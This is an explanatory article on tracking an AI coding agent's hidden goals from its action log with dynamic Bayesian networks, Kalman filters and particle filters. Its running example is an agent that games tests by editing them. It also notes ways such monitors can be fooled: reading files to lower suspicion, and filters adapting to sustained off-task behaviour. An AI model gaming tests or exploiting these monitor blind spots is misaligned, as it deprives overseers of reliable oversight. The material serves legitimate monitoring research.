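# Tracking an AI agent's hidden goals from its action log with dynamic Bayesian networks

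## The two-timeslice model and the action log

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a probabilistic model of a system that changes over time, where an observer sees some of the variables and has to infer the others. Engineers have used such models to recognise speech, track aircraft and monitor freeway traffic. An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by calling software tools one after another, poses a similar problem. Its operator can record every call but must infer their purpose. Can a DBN, updated after each recorded action, track what a deployed agent is trying to do?

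Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a function that mishandles dates. Its log contains some file reads, an edit to the source code, a failed test run, and then an edit to one of the tests. The agent may be fixing the bug and have found a test that expected the wrong answer, or it may only be trying to get the tests to pass in the quickest way. Either goal could produce all four kinds of entry, but probably in different proportions. A DBN uses that difference to compute a probability for each goal.

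### A network repeated over time

A Bayesian network, the static ancestor of the DBN, is a graph whose nodes stand for random variables. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and they never form a directed cycle. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the method, reads the arrows as causal influences. The conditional probabilities of each node given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, specify the strength of those influences. Missing arrows represent assumptions of independence. Under those assumptions, the probability of any complete set of values is the product of the probabilities of each node's value given its parents' values.

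For the coding agent at a single moment, two nodes are enough. One is the goal G, with the values *fix* (repair the bug) and *pass* (get the tests to pass). An arrow leads from it to the action A. The table that goes with the arrow might look like this, with numbers invented for the example:

| Action | Probability if the goal is *fix* | Probability if the goal is *pass* |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.40 | 0.25 |
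| Edit the source | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Run the tests | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Edit the tests | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) extends a Bayesian network to represent change over time. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 2002), a doctoral thesis that became a standard reference, defines a DBN as a pair of networks. The first gives the starting probabilities for the first time slice. The second, the two-timeslice model (2TBN), specifies how slice t depends on slice t−1. Arrows can run within a slice or forward from one slice to the next. To model a log of 200 actions, one starts with the first slice and applies the 2TBN 199 times, which is called unrolling. The word "dynamic" refers to the system being modeled; the structure of the graph does not change.

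Write Xₜ for the hidden state at step t, meaning whatever the model places behind the log without its ever appearing there, and Aₜ for the action at that step. In the simplest arrangement, the joint probability of n hidden states and n actions is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ, A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(X₁) · P(A₁ | X₁) · ∏ P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) · P(Aₜ | Xₜ),

where the product runs over t = 2, …, n. P(X₁) is the observer's opinion before the first action. P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) is the transition model, the probabilities with which the hidden state stays or changes between steps. P(Aₜ | Xₜ) is the action model. The literature calls it the emission or observation model, since what the agent does is what the observer sees.

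Let the operator begin with a probability of 0.9 for *fix*, and let either goal carry over to the next step with probability 0.98. Take the log "read a file, edit the source, run the tests, edit the tests". Its joint probability with the goal *fix* at all four steps is

0.9 × 0.40 × (0.98 × 0.30) × (0.98 × 0.25) × (0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00127.

With *pass* at all four steps, the same calculation gives

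0.1 × 0.25 × (0.98 × 0.20) × (0.98 × 0.30) × (0.98 × 0.25) ≈ 0.00035.

The sequence in which the goal changes just before the last action, with *fix* three times and then *pass*, comes to about 0.00013. The odds of constant *fix* against constant *pass* were 9 to 1 before the log began and rose to 18 to 1 after three ordinary-looking actions. The edit to the tests, which is five times as likely under *pass*, cut them to 3.6 to 1. Four steps allow 16 sequences of goals, but 200 steps allow more than 10⁶⁰, which is too many to add up one by one. Filtering avoids this sum by computing the observer's belief about the present state recursively.

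The little table leaves out something that any serious action model needs. An agent of either kind is more likely to run the tests just after an edit than just after another test run, so the probabilities should depend on the visible situation as well as on the goal. Murphy's definition has room for this, since inputs may condition both the transition model and the action model. A more recent paper, Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, builds the goal in explicitly, as part of a design for agents that learn from reward. Each step there contributes four factors:

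- the policy, which is the probability of an action, and of declaring the goal done, given the agent's memory and its current goal;
- the response of the environment;
- the update of the agent's memory;
- the choice of the next goal.

The goal can change only after the agent declares it done. Murphy interprets such a variable in two ways. An agent that picks its own goals can treat them as internal actions whose values it knows. If the goals are unrecorded, they are latent explanations that an observer must infer from the agent's behaviour. An observer who has only the action log must therefore use the second interpretation.

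### One hidden variable or several

The worked example is a hidden Markov model (HMM), the simplest two-timeslice model, with one discrete hidden variable and one observation per step. HMMs already track states of mind in people. *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention* (2026) uses an HMM with two hidden states, attentive and inattentive, to estimate a listener's state from electrical recordings of the brain. Its online version uses only past and current measurements, as a monitor of a running agent would have to.

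The Kalman model, used in radar and navigation, has the same graph, but its hidden state is a vector of real numbers, and linear equations with Gaussian noise replace the tables. The transition is Xₜ = F·Xₜ₋₁ + noise and the observation is Yₜ = C·Xₜ + noise, where F and C are fixed matrices. Murphy's thesis uses the example of an object moving in a plane. The instruments measure only its position, with noise, and the filter estimates its velocity from those measurements. The Gaussian assumption limits the belief to a single peak. Murphy illustrates this limit with a bird flying towards an obstacle. The bird will probably swerve left or right, and a single-peaked forecast cannot express that. The coding agent presents the same problem because there is no goal halfway between *fix* and *pass*. A Kalman model would suit something that changes gradually, such as the position of a robot arm, better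 than a choice between two aims.

A goal alone is a thin description of what a coding agent is up to. The agent is also in some phase of its work (exploring, editing, testing or reporting), and it may or may not have met an obstacle, say a test that still fails after several attempts. An HMM can hold all of this only as a single merged variable with 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 values. Its transition table then has 16 rows with 15 free entries each, 240 numbers in total. A DBN keeps the variables apart and lets each depend on only a few others:

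| Variable | Depends on | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | previous goal; whether the agent had already met an obstacle | 4 |
| Phase | previous phase; present goal | 24 |
| Obstacle | previous obstacle status; present phase | 8 |

The separate tables contain 36 numbers in total, compared with 240 in the merged table. The gap grows quickly with more variables, because merging N variables with k values each produces one variable with kᴺ values. The separate tables are also easier to read and dispute. An engineer who suspects that agents turn to *pass* after getting stuck can check one row of the goal table instead of dozens of entries in the merged table.

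The split mainly saves estimation and bookkeeping, and may save little computation. Murphy's chapter *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002) explains that hidden variables that start out independent become correlated once they share an observed effect. For example, a run of failed tests could come from the phase or from an obstacle, and evidence for one weakens the case for the other. Exact calculation in most DBNs therefore has to keep track of all the combinations, though this hardly matters with 16 of them. An online tutorial, *Dynamic Bayesian Networks (DBNs)*, recommends the plain HMM when one variable is enough.

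### What the log holds, and how long a slice is

The evidence an observer can give such a model depends on what the agent's software records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of these records. The entries are generated by code wrapped around the agent or by code that intercepts its calls to outside tools. Logging practices vary a good deal. A log may include the inputs and results of each operation, timestamps, token counts, costs, the permissions in force and the state of the surrounding workflow. It includes reasoning only if the agent explicitly exposes some, for instance as a written plan.

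An action log is the time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results. It omits the activity inside the neural network, the options that the agent considered and dropped, and whatever happens beyond the recorded interface. If the agent runs a script that rewrites forty files, the log may contain only one line. Wang and colleagues caution that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for a given conclusion.

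Someone also has to assign each raw log entry one of the model's action labels. A call that writes to a file in the test folder becomes "edit the tests", whatever the edit contains, so correcting a wrong expected value and deleting the check altogether get the same label. Finer labels would distinguish the two, but would require estimating more probabilities from fewer examples of each action.

A slice can cover one action or a fixed stretch of clock time. In Murphy's thesis, the index advances by one whenever a new observation arrives. This is the natural choice for an agent's log, because every slice then contains exactly one action, and an hour spent waiting for a build does not by itself change the belief about the agent's goal. With slices of, say, one minute, some would be empty and others would hold a dozen actions, and the action model would have to cover both cases. However, fixed-length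 slices would let inactivity count as evidence and make it easier to represent influences that depend on clock time, such as an approaching deadline. Each probability in the transition model describes a change over one slice, so its meaning depends on which kind of slice the modeller chooses.

### How long a state lasts

Let *a* be the probability that a state carries over from one slice to the next. The state lasts exactly d slices with probability aᵈ⁻¹(1 − a), since it must carry over d − 1 times and then change. The average duration L, also called the dwell time, satisfies L = 1 + aL, because the state occupies the present slice and, with probability *a*, carries over and lasts another L slices on average. Solving for L gives L = 1/(1 − a).

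Setting the coding agent's value to 0.98 therefore amounts to assuming that its goals last 50 actions on average. A value of 0.9 would mean 10 actions, and 0.999 would mean 1,000. Most engineers could say whether 50 or 100 actions is closer to how long their agents keep a goal, though few people have a feeling for the difference between 0.98 and 0.99.

The value of *a* depends on slice length. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives the example of a robot foreman at a factory, which estimates that the probability of a truck still waiting at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes. With 15-minute slices, *a* is 0.95 and the average wait is 20 slices, or five hours. With one-hour slices, *a* has to be 0.95⁴, about 0.81, and the average wait is 5.4 hours, slightly longer because waits are counted in whole hours. If a modeller switched to one-hour slices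 but kept *a* at 0.95, the average wait would become 20 hours. The same mistake is possible when switching an agent's model from one slice per action to one slice per minute.

Under a constant *a*, the most probable duration is one slice, however close *a* is to 1. At 0.98, about half of all spells end within 35 slices, although the average is 50. This distribution seems tolerable for a goal that might change at any moment, but it fits badly with a phase of work that has a typical length. For such phases, Murphy's chapter suggests replacing the state with a chain of copies that have identical action probabilities. A chain of five copies, each carrying over with probability 0.9, also lasts 50 slices on average, but never fewer than five.

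### Where the model came from

Dean and Kanazawa worked on automated planning at Brown University. Planning programs of the time mostly assumed that a fact, once true, stayed true until some predicted event made it false. Their counterexample was a newspaper left on a train, whose owner can be fairly sure it will be gone by the next ride without knowing who will take it or when. So they attached a rate of decay to each fact, and found that with exponential decay the probability at each time step can be computed from its value at the previous step alone. Their technical report *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (1989) expressed the idea as a network, and Murphy credits the DBN to this report. An agent's goal is like the newspaper in that it may well change during a long run without the observer being able to name the event that changed it.

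Paul Dagum, at Stanford, reached a very similar structure through work on forecasting. In *Dynamic Network Models for Forecasting* (1992), Dagum, Galper and Horvitz took a static network for sales of American cars in Japan, repeated it at monthly intervals, and drew arrows both within a month and from one month to the next. They also re-estimated the probabilities as new data arrived, and allowed arrows to skip several months where an effect is slow to appear. Dagum wrote in *Forecasting Sleep Apnea with Dynamic Network Models* (1993) that, unlike classical time-series analysis, this approach does not have to assume linear relationships and normal distributions. Murphy's thesis then brought HMMs, Kalman models and many variants under one definition, whose standard assumptions are a memory of one step and fixed parameters.

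For such a model to track a deployed agent's goal from its action log, five things have to be true:

1. There is something in the agent's behaviour for a goal variable to stand for, and the observer can list its possible values in advance.
2. Each goal makes some actions more likely than others, in a way that the observer knows well enough to write down as an action model.
3. Different goals leave different logs, so that enough data could tell them apart.
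4. Given the present hidden state, the earlier past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state or action.
5. The transition and action models stay the same from step to step, and from the logs that supplied their numbers to the log under observation.

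## Filtering the hidden state after each action

If all five conditions hold, the observer has a complete list of goals and correct transition and action models. Filtering then gives the observer a belief about the agent's current goal after every log entry. The observer computes each new belief from only the previous belief and the newest action, however long the log is, so the method is practical for monitoring a running agent.

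### Predict, then update

Write πₜ(j) for the observer's probability, after t actions, that the hidden state has the value j. Between one action and the next the state may have changed, so the observer first sums over all the states the agent could have been in:

predicted πₜ(j) = Σᵢ πₜ₋₁(i) · P(Xₜ = j | Xₜ₋₁ = i).

This is the rule of total probability with one simplification. In general the chance of moving from i to j could depend on the whole log so far, and the Markov assumption removes that dependence. The observer then takes account of the new action aₜ by Bayes' rule:

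πₜ(j) = predicted πₜ(j) · P(Aₜ = aₜ | Xₜ = j) / cₜ.

Dividing by cₜ, the sum of the numerators over all j, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This sum is also the probability that the model gave to action aₜ before the agent took it. Boyen and Koller (2013, first published in 1998) note in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* that, under the Markov assumption, the belief contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. If the model is right, an operator could therefore delete the log after each update and forecast just as well.

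In the coding example, *fix* becomes goal A and *pass* becomes goal B, which now covers any means of getting the tests to pass. From here on the example uses slightly different invented numbers, which treat the two goals less symmetrically. The operator starts with a probability of 0.05 for goal B. At each step goal A turns into goal B with probability 0.02, and goal B turns into goal A with probability 0.10, so the goals last 50 and 10 actions on average. Where an observer might get the action probabilities is a separate problem. Here they are:

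| Action | Under goal A | Under goal B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Edit the source | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Run the tests | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Edit the tests | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |

Let the log be "read a file, run the tests, edit the tests, edit the tests". The starting belief already refers to the first step, so the operator only has to update it. Goal B gets 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 and goal A gets 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.380, which makes the belief in B 0.010/0.390, or 0.026. Before the second action the operator predicts 0.90 × 0.026 + 0.02 × 0.974 = 0.043, and then updates on the test run. The whole calculation looks like this:

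| Action | Belief in B before the action | Probability the model gave the action | Belief in B after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.050 | 0.390 | 0.026 |
| Run the tests | 0.043 | 0.252 | 0.051 |
| Edit the tests | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.293 |
| Edit the tests | 0.278 | 0.119 | 0.698 |

Each test edit multiplies the odds on goal B by six. The first one still leaves goal A more than twice as likely as goal B, because the odds before it were about 1 to 14. Before the second, the odds are about 1 to 2.6, and the edit raises them to 2.3 to 1.

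The belief in goal B can fall as quickly as it rose. If the agent now reads three files in a row, the belief drops to 0.46, then 0.27, then 0.15. Each read halves the odds of goal B, and the transition model gives an agent with goal B a 10 percent chance per step of going back to fixing the bug. An agent could therefore make itself look harmless just by reading some files.

The effect of the starting belief fades over time. An operator who began at 0.5 instead of 0.05 would reach 0.93 after the same four actions. With no evidence, the transition model alone would move either operator's belief towards 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or one in six, closing 12 percent of the remaining gap at each step. That long-run figure is more than three times the starting belief of 0.05. Choosing the two switching probabilities therefore also means assuming how common goal B is, even if the operator doesn't intend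 to.

### The past, the future and the likeliest path

The same model supports other inferences about a log, which Murphy's chapter distinguishes by what the observer knows and which step they concern. Filtering concerns the present step, given all the actions so far. Smoothing concerns an earlier step, given the later actions as well. Prediction concerns a future step. Decoding, usually with the Viterbi algorithm, looks for the single most probable sequence of hidden states.

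Smoothing needs a second pass through the log, from end to beginning. For each step and each possible goal, the observer calculates the probability of the later actions given that goal, multiplies it by the filtered belief and rescales. If the agent had goal B at the first test edit, the chance of a second test edit was 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.275. If it had goal A, the chance was 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.055. The second edit therefore multiplies the odds of goal B over goal A at the first edit by five.

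| Action | Filtered belief in B | Smoothed belief in B, after all four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.026 | 0.260 |
| Run the tests | 0.051 | 0.478 |
| Edit the tests | 0.293 | 0.674 |
| Edit the tests | 0.698 | 0.698 |

Given the later actions, the agent was almost as likely to have had goal B as goal A when it ran the tests. The smoothed column is the right one for a post-mortem, but only the filtered column is available in time to decide whether to stop the agent. Fixed-lag smoothing is a compromise in which the observer waits for a few more actions before judging each step. Here, waiting for one more action would have raised the figure for the first test edit from 0.293 to 0.674, but the agent would have made another edit in the meantime.

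Later evidence can also lower the probability that an agent had a particular goal at an earlier step. After the three file reads described above, the smoothed probability that the agent had goal B at its second test edit falls from 0.698 to 0.38, because goals tend to persist and reading is more typical of goal A.

Prediction applies the transition model without updating on new actions. If the current belief in goal B is 0.698, the predicted belief is 0.63 one step ahead and 0.31 ten steps ahead. Combining the one-step prediction with the action model gives a 21 percent chance that the next action is another test edit.

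The most likely path can disagree with the filter, as it does in this example. The Viterbi algorithm finds this path by replacing the sum in the prediction step with a maximum and recording which previous state produced it. Here the most likely path is goal A at all four steps, with 29 percent of the total probability. Goal B throughout has 25 percent, a switch to goal B after the file read has 21 percent, and a switch after the test run has 19 percent. An operator who looked only at the most likely path would conclude that the agent was still fixing the bug, even though the paths ending in goal B together have 70 percent of the probability.

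### The Kalman filter and its innovation

When the hidden state is a quantity instead of a choice, the Kalman filter carries out the same two steps on a mean m and a variance V. The linear model introduced earlier has a transition matrix F and an observation matrix C. Let Q be the variance of the noise that disturbs the state, and R the variance of the noise that disturbs the measurement. The prediction is

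m⁻ = F·m and V⁻ = F·V·Fᵀ + Q,

and the update after a reading y is

e = y − C·m⁻, S = C·V⁻·Cᵀ + R, K = V⁻·Cᵀ·S⁻¹,

m = m⁻ + K·e and V = V⁻ − K·S·Kᵀ.

The superscript minus marks values before the reading, and ᵀ denotes the transpose. The innovation e is the difference between the reading and the prediction, S is the variance of e under the model, and K is the gain, which determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

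Suppose a second program scores how far each of the coding agent's actions strays from the assigned task, with 0 meaning fully on task. The operator wants to estimate the slowly changing drift behind these noisy scores. Let F and C both be 1. The operator starts with mean 0 and variance 0.04, and sets the process noise Q to 0.01 and the measurement noise R to 0.25. The first score is 0.8.

Before the score is applied, the variance grows to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The gain is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.167, so the new mean is 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.133 and the new variance is 0.042. A second score of 0.8 is 0.667 above the mean, and the gain is now 0.171, so the mean rises to 0.248. The estimate stays well below the scores because the operator set the score noise much higher than the drift noise. With these settings the gain levels off at 0.181, so each score moves the estimate less than a fifth of the way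 toward it.

We can also use the innovations to check the model. If the model is right, they scatter around zero with variance S and show no pattern over time. The first innovation in the example, 0.8, is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable. A first score of 2 would be 3.7 standard deviations out and would suggest a problem with the noise settings, the scoring program or the assumption of slow drift. A long run of innovations with the same sign would also be suspicious, even if each was small.

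The filter does not adjust for this warning automatically. V, S and K depend on F, C, Q and R but not on the readings, so the reported uncertainty after two scores of 0.8 is the same as after two scores of 20. An operator has to inspect the innovations separately.

The discrete filter also computes cₜ, the probability that the model gave to each action. For the first test edit, it was only 0.066. Dividing by cₜ removes this information from the belief. If an action had probability 0.001 under goal A and 0.003 under goal B, the odds on B would triple, even though neither goal may explain the action. A monitor that stores only the belief cannot tell whether B explains the action well or only better than A does.

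### Two goals have no average

A Gaussian belief suits the drift score because every value between 0 and 0.8 is possible, and 0.248 is a reasonable summary of what the operator knows. It doesn't suit a choice between two goals, because its single peak falls between them. If goal A is coded as 0 and goal B as 1, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the belief after the four logged actions peaks at 0.698, a value that no agent in the model can have.

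Goals in physical space have the same problem. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) gives an example with three candidate destinations of nearly equal probability. Their average can lie outside every predicted goal region. Picking the most probable candidate would be wrong nearly two times in three, because its probability is only a little over one third. The paper's solution is to report the whole distribution.

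### Switching between Kalman models

An operator might want to track a discrete state, such as the agent's goal, together with a continuous one, such as a drift score. The score might stay near zero while the agent has goal A and rise slowly under goal B. In a switching Kalman model, a discrete variable, here the goal, selects the linear equations that apply at each step.

Exact filtering then becomes much harder. Murphy (1998) explains in *Switching Kalman Filters* that with M possible goals, the belief after t steps is a mixture of Mᵗ Gaussians, one for each possible history of goals. Two goals produce 16 Gaussians after four actions and 1,024 after ten. The purely discrete filter had the same number of histories, but it could add up the probabilities of those ending in the same goal. In the switching model, each history has its own mean for the drift score, and sometimes its own variance,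 so combining them into one Gaussian would lose information.

This growth reflects the difficulty of the problem, not a flaw in one algorithm. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (Lerner, 2013) proves that inference is NP-hard in a class of models that includes switching Kalman filters, even when the graph is a very simple tree-like one. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Approximate inference is also intractable unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, so approximations may still work on particular problems.

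The most common approximation merges Gaussians after every step. The merged mean is the weighted average of the old means, and the merged variance is the weighted average of the old variances plus the weighted variance of the old means. Suppose the drift score has mean 0.1 under one history, with weight 0.3, and mean 0.9 under another, with weight 0.7, and each has variance 0.01. The merged Gaussian has mean 0.66 and variance 0.144. It is the closest single Gaussian to the original pair, but it peaks at a score that is unlikely under either history.

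The error is smaller if the observer merges only histories that end in the same goal, which keeps a separate Gaussian for each goal. For M goals, the version that Murphy calls GPB2 takes M² Kalman updates per step, and a similar method, the interacting multiple model algorithm, takes M. *Expectation Propogation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (2013) describes GPB2 as one of the most popular algorithms for such models. With two goals and one score, GPB2 needs only four small calculations per action, so its main drawback is the loss of accuracy.

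With more computation, a filter can keep more detail. *Sequential Inference for Latent Force Models* (2012) keeps a chosen number I of Gaussians, merges only the excess, and runs I·M² Kalman filters per step. The filter in *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still merges the incoming mixture into one Gaussian per regime before each prediction.

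The operator can also avoid this problem by treating the score as the quantity of interest, rather than as a noisy measurement of another hidden variable. The goal is then the only hidden variable, though the score may still depend on its own previous value. Exact filtering takes as little computation as in the worked example, but every error of the scoring program now counts as evidence about the goal.

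### Particle filters

A discrete model can also become too large to filter exactly. The network with goal, phase and obstacle had 16 combinations of values, so updating the belief directly involves 16 × 16 = 256 products. Ten variables with four values each have over a million combinations. Murphy shows that an exact filter need only carry forward the variables with arrows into the next slice, but in a model of persistent goals and phases, nearly all the variables may have such arrows.

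Particle filtering represents the belief by a set of N samples, or particles. Each is a complete guess at the hidden state. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) calls it the most widely used approximation for DBNs. After each action the filter does the following:

- it moves every particle to a new state, drawn at random from the transition model;
- it weights each particle by the probability of the logged action in that state;
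- it draws N new particles from the old ones, with heavy particles more likely to leave copies.

With 1,000 particles in the worked example, about 50 would start with goal B. About 26 would remain after the file read, and about 698 would have goal B at the end. With 20 particles there is a 36 percent chance that none starts with goal B at all, and the filter would have to wait for a random switch to introduce it. A small particle filter is therefore weakest on rare goals, which are the ones that a monitor is for. (With two goals there is no reason to use particles, since the exact calculation is easier.)

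Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013, first published in 2000) explain in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* that redrawing is necessary because the weights otherwise grow more and more unequal, and typically one particle soon has almost all the weight. Redrawing takes time proportional to N, but it can fill the set with copies of a few earlier particles. The usual version also moves the particles before taking the newest action into account, so it may waste computation on many particles that land in states where that action was improbable.

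In theory, a particle filter's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of particles, however many hidden variables there are. The constant in front of 1/N usually grows exponentially with time, although stronger assumptions, such as a discrete state space, can prevent this. In practice, particle filters do poorly with many hidden variables, because each particle is one complete guess at the hidden state, and a modest number of guesses covers very little of a large space.

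A Rao-Blackwellised particle filter samples only some of the variables and computes the rest exactly for each sample. For the coding agent, each particle could hold one possible history of goals and a Kalman filter for the drift score. The goal history determines the linear equations at every step, so the filter doesn't need to sample the score. Doucet and colleagues prove that computing some variables exactly never increases the variance of the weights. Each particle takes more computation to update, so the method is worthwhile when the exact calculation removes a lot of random variation.

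Their robot example shows how much computation the method can save. A robot with unreliable motors and colour sensors moves on a grid of black and white cells, and has to learn the map while working out where it is. A 10 × 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps. But the cells are independent of one another once the robot's path is given, so the filter samples only paths and computes the probability of each cell's colour exactly. It learned the map well with 100 particles. In a smaller one-dimensional world, 50 particles gave results very similar to exact inference.

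### The Boyen-Koller approximation

Boyen and Koller's method uses no sampling. After each exact update, it replaces the joint belief with a product of separate beliefs about groups of variables. For the coding agent, the observer would store separate distributions for the goal, the phase and the obstacle, and multiply them together before the next step.

Keeping separate beliefs for each group loses the connection between the groups. Suppose the log leaves two equally likely explanations: the agent has goal B and has met an obstacle, or it has goal A and has not met one. The separate beliefs are 0.5 for each goal and 0.5 for an obstacle. Their product assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, so half the probability goes to combinations that the log had ruled out.

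One might expect such errors to pile up. Boyen and Koller prove that on average they do not, because random changes in the hidden state gradually erase the difference between a right and a wrong belief. They measure the difference between a true belief p and an approximation q by the relative entropy Σ p·ln(p/q). The mixing rate γ measures how much the next-state distributions from any two starting states must overlap. From goals A and B the chances of having goal A next are 0.98 and 0.10, and the chances of having goal B next are 0.02 and 0.90. The overlap is 0.10 + 0.02, so γ is 0.12. Each transition shrinks the relative entropy by at least the factor 1 − γ, here 0.88. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected total stays below

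ε + (1 − γ)·ε + (1 − γ)²·ε + … = ε/γ,

which for γ = 0.12 is about eight times the error of a single step.

In a test on a freeway-traffic network with ten variables in its belief state, split into two groups of five, the method took 0.11 seconds per update instead of 1.72, a 15-fold speedup. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the relative entropy averaged 0.0007 and peaked at 0.065. On a network for a water purification plant, the speedup was 31-fold and the average error was 0.006. The error depended heavily on how the variables were grouped. In a comparison on the freeway network, the two groups of five had an average error of 0.0006, while three groups chosen without regard to the network's structure had an average error of 0.13.

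The theorem guarantees less accuracy than these results suggest. For the two groups of five, the guaranteed mixing rate was only 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the error bound is 25 million times the error of one step. The good accuracy is an experimental finding, averaged over observations that the researchers generated from the model itself. They warn that the error after a very unlikely sequence can be large. A log in which an agent abandons its task may well be such a sequence.

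Persistent goals also loosen the error bound. If each goal changed with probability 0.001 per step, γ would be 0.002 and the bound would be 500 times the one-step error. According to Murphy, the Boyen-Koller method does worst with deterministic transitions and uninformative observations, and best with very random transitions or noiseless observations. The reverse holds for particle filters that draw from the transition model. In the robot's one-dimensional world, the fully separated Boyen-Koller filter gave poor estimates because it ignored the correlations between cells.

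*Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that particle filters need many samples, while the Boyen-Koller method needs small groups of variables. If the hidden state is only a goal variable with a handful of values and two or three other variables, an observer can compute the belief exactly, without either method.

### Filters that track an agent's destination

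Filters can already infer the goals of agents that move through space, at least in simulation. Wang and colleagues define an agent's intent as the centre and radius of a goal region, together with a time of arrival. The observer receives noisy measurements of the agent's position and knows the equation that an agent with a given intent would use to steer. Each of 1,200 particles represents one possible intent and has its own Kalman filter for the agent's position. Particles gain weight when their predicted positions fit the observations. When too few particles have most of the weight, the particle filter copies the high-weight ones and adds some new ones at random.

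In 100 simulated runs, with arrival times of at least 20 seconds, the filter settled on the intent after 3.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Its final estimate of the goal's position was off by about 0.23 metres, and its estimated arrival time was off by 0.7 seconds.

This result is strong, but the conditions favored the observer. The simulated agents obeyed the equation of motion that the observer assumed, and their goals did not change during a run. The test for whether the observer has settled on the intent compares the estimate with the true intent, which a real observer would not know. There is also no similar equation for how a coding agent moves towards passing tests, so the observer has to use an action model whose accuracy is uncertain.

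In *The Constitutional Filter*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2024) used a particle filter to track real ships near New York from recorded positions. They added logical rules that the ships should follow but might not, such as staying in sufficiently deep water. A "trust ratio" between 0 and 1 blends these rules with a uniform distribution, and at 0 the method reduces to an ordinary particle filter. The researchers learned the ratio from past journeys, separately for different kinds of vessel and situation. The rules helped for about 89 percent of vessels, those whose best ratio was above zero.

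A similar ratio could soften a doubtful action model for a software agent, but it would have to come from logs of agents with similar habits. Kohaut and colleagues held theirs constant throughout each journey. They were also tracking a ship's position, which later measurements can confirm, and we can't confirm an agent's goal that way. With 2,000 particles, an ordinary update took 0.004 seconds, and evaluating the rules during the update raised this to 0.83 seconds. Many agents' tool calls take longer than that, so speed would not be an obstacle.

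### The innovation in a reasoning system

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) applied the innovation to a system that searched repeatedly to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several pieces of text. At each of 30 steps, a vector summarising the system's reasoning so far served as the prediction of the next passage it would retrieve. The innovation was the distance in meaning between this prediction and the actual passage. A monitor squared and rescaled the innovation, averaged it over three steps, and raised an alarm when the average exceeded the 95th percentile of undisturbed runs.

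In the experiment, the system's search queries were secretly replaced from step 5 onwards with queries from a different question. The monitor detected this in 79 percent of 120 runs, after 7.8 steps on average. The system returned to stable behaviour in only 3 percent of the detected cases, or about three runs, so the reported mean recovery time of four steps is based on very little data. According to the discussion, rollback to an earlier state makes recovery more frequent, but removing rollback raised the recovery rate from 3 to 11 percent.

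The system uses the form of a Kalman filter without its probabilities, as Or acknowledges. It has no tested model of linear dynamics or Gaussian noise, and it uses a fixed gain of 0.35 instead of computing one from variances. The filter also reads the system's internal vector, which an observer with only an action log does not have. The disturbance was a faulty search tool, so the experiment did not test whether a monitor can detect a change of goal.

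One of its findings is still relevant to goals. A version of the system without the repair mechanisms adapted to the wrong passages. Its innovations shrank while its reasoning moved further from the original question, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 7 percent of runs. The scalar Kalman filter behaves the same way. After ten drift scores of 0.8, the estimated drift is 0.69, and another score of 0.8 produces an innovation of only 0.11. The agent is as far off task as before, but the filter's estimate has moved closer to the observed scores. A small innovation means that the agent is behaving as predicted, which is also true of an agent that has been pursuing the wrong goal for some time.

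## What counts as a goal inside the model

A filter assigns probability only to the hidden states that someone has listed. In the coding example, the operator chose two, goal A (fix the bug) and goal B (get the tests to pass by any means). For a deployed agent, choosing the states depends on the first of the five conditions, which is that something in the agent's behaviour must correspond to a goal and the observer must know the goal's possible values in advance.

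### Tasks, subgoals, phases, preferences and situations

Someone who asks what an agent is trying to do may have several different things in mind.

| Kind | Example for the coding agent | When it changes within a run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed task | Fix the function that mishandles dates | Only when the user sends a new instruction |
| Subgoal | Find the line that reads the month | Whenever the agent finishes it or gives up |
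| Phase of work | Reading, drafting, testing | Every few actions, or every few dozen |
| Standing preference | Small edits rather than large ones | Hardly ever |
| Wider situation | Stuck, misinformed about the date format, short of budget | When something happens, such as another failed test |

The operator knows the instructed task, so the model needs no hidden variable for it. The model includes a goal variable because the agent may be pursuing something else. Goal A matches the instruction and goal B does not.

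Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, divide an agent's hidden mental state into goals, beliefs, the rewards it attaches to its goals, and the costs it attaches to actions. All of these affect the same few kinds of action, so a model that leaves out a relevant one will attribute its effects to another. The paper's models include only the parts a scene needs. For example, an agent that sees everything needs no separate belief variable, because its beliefs always match the facts. A coding agent does need one, because it sees only the files it has opened and may be wrong about the rest.

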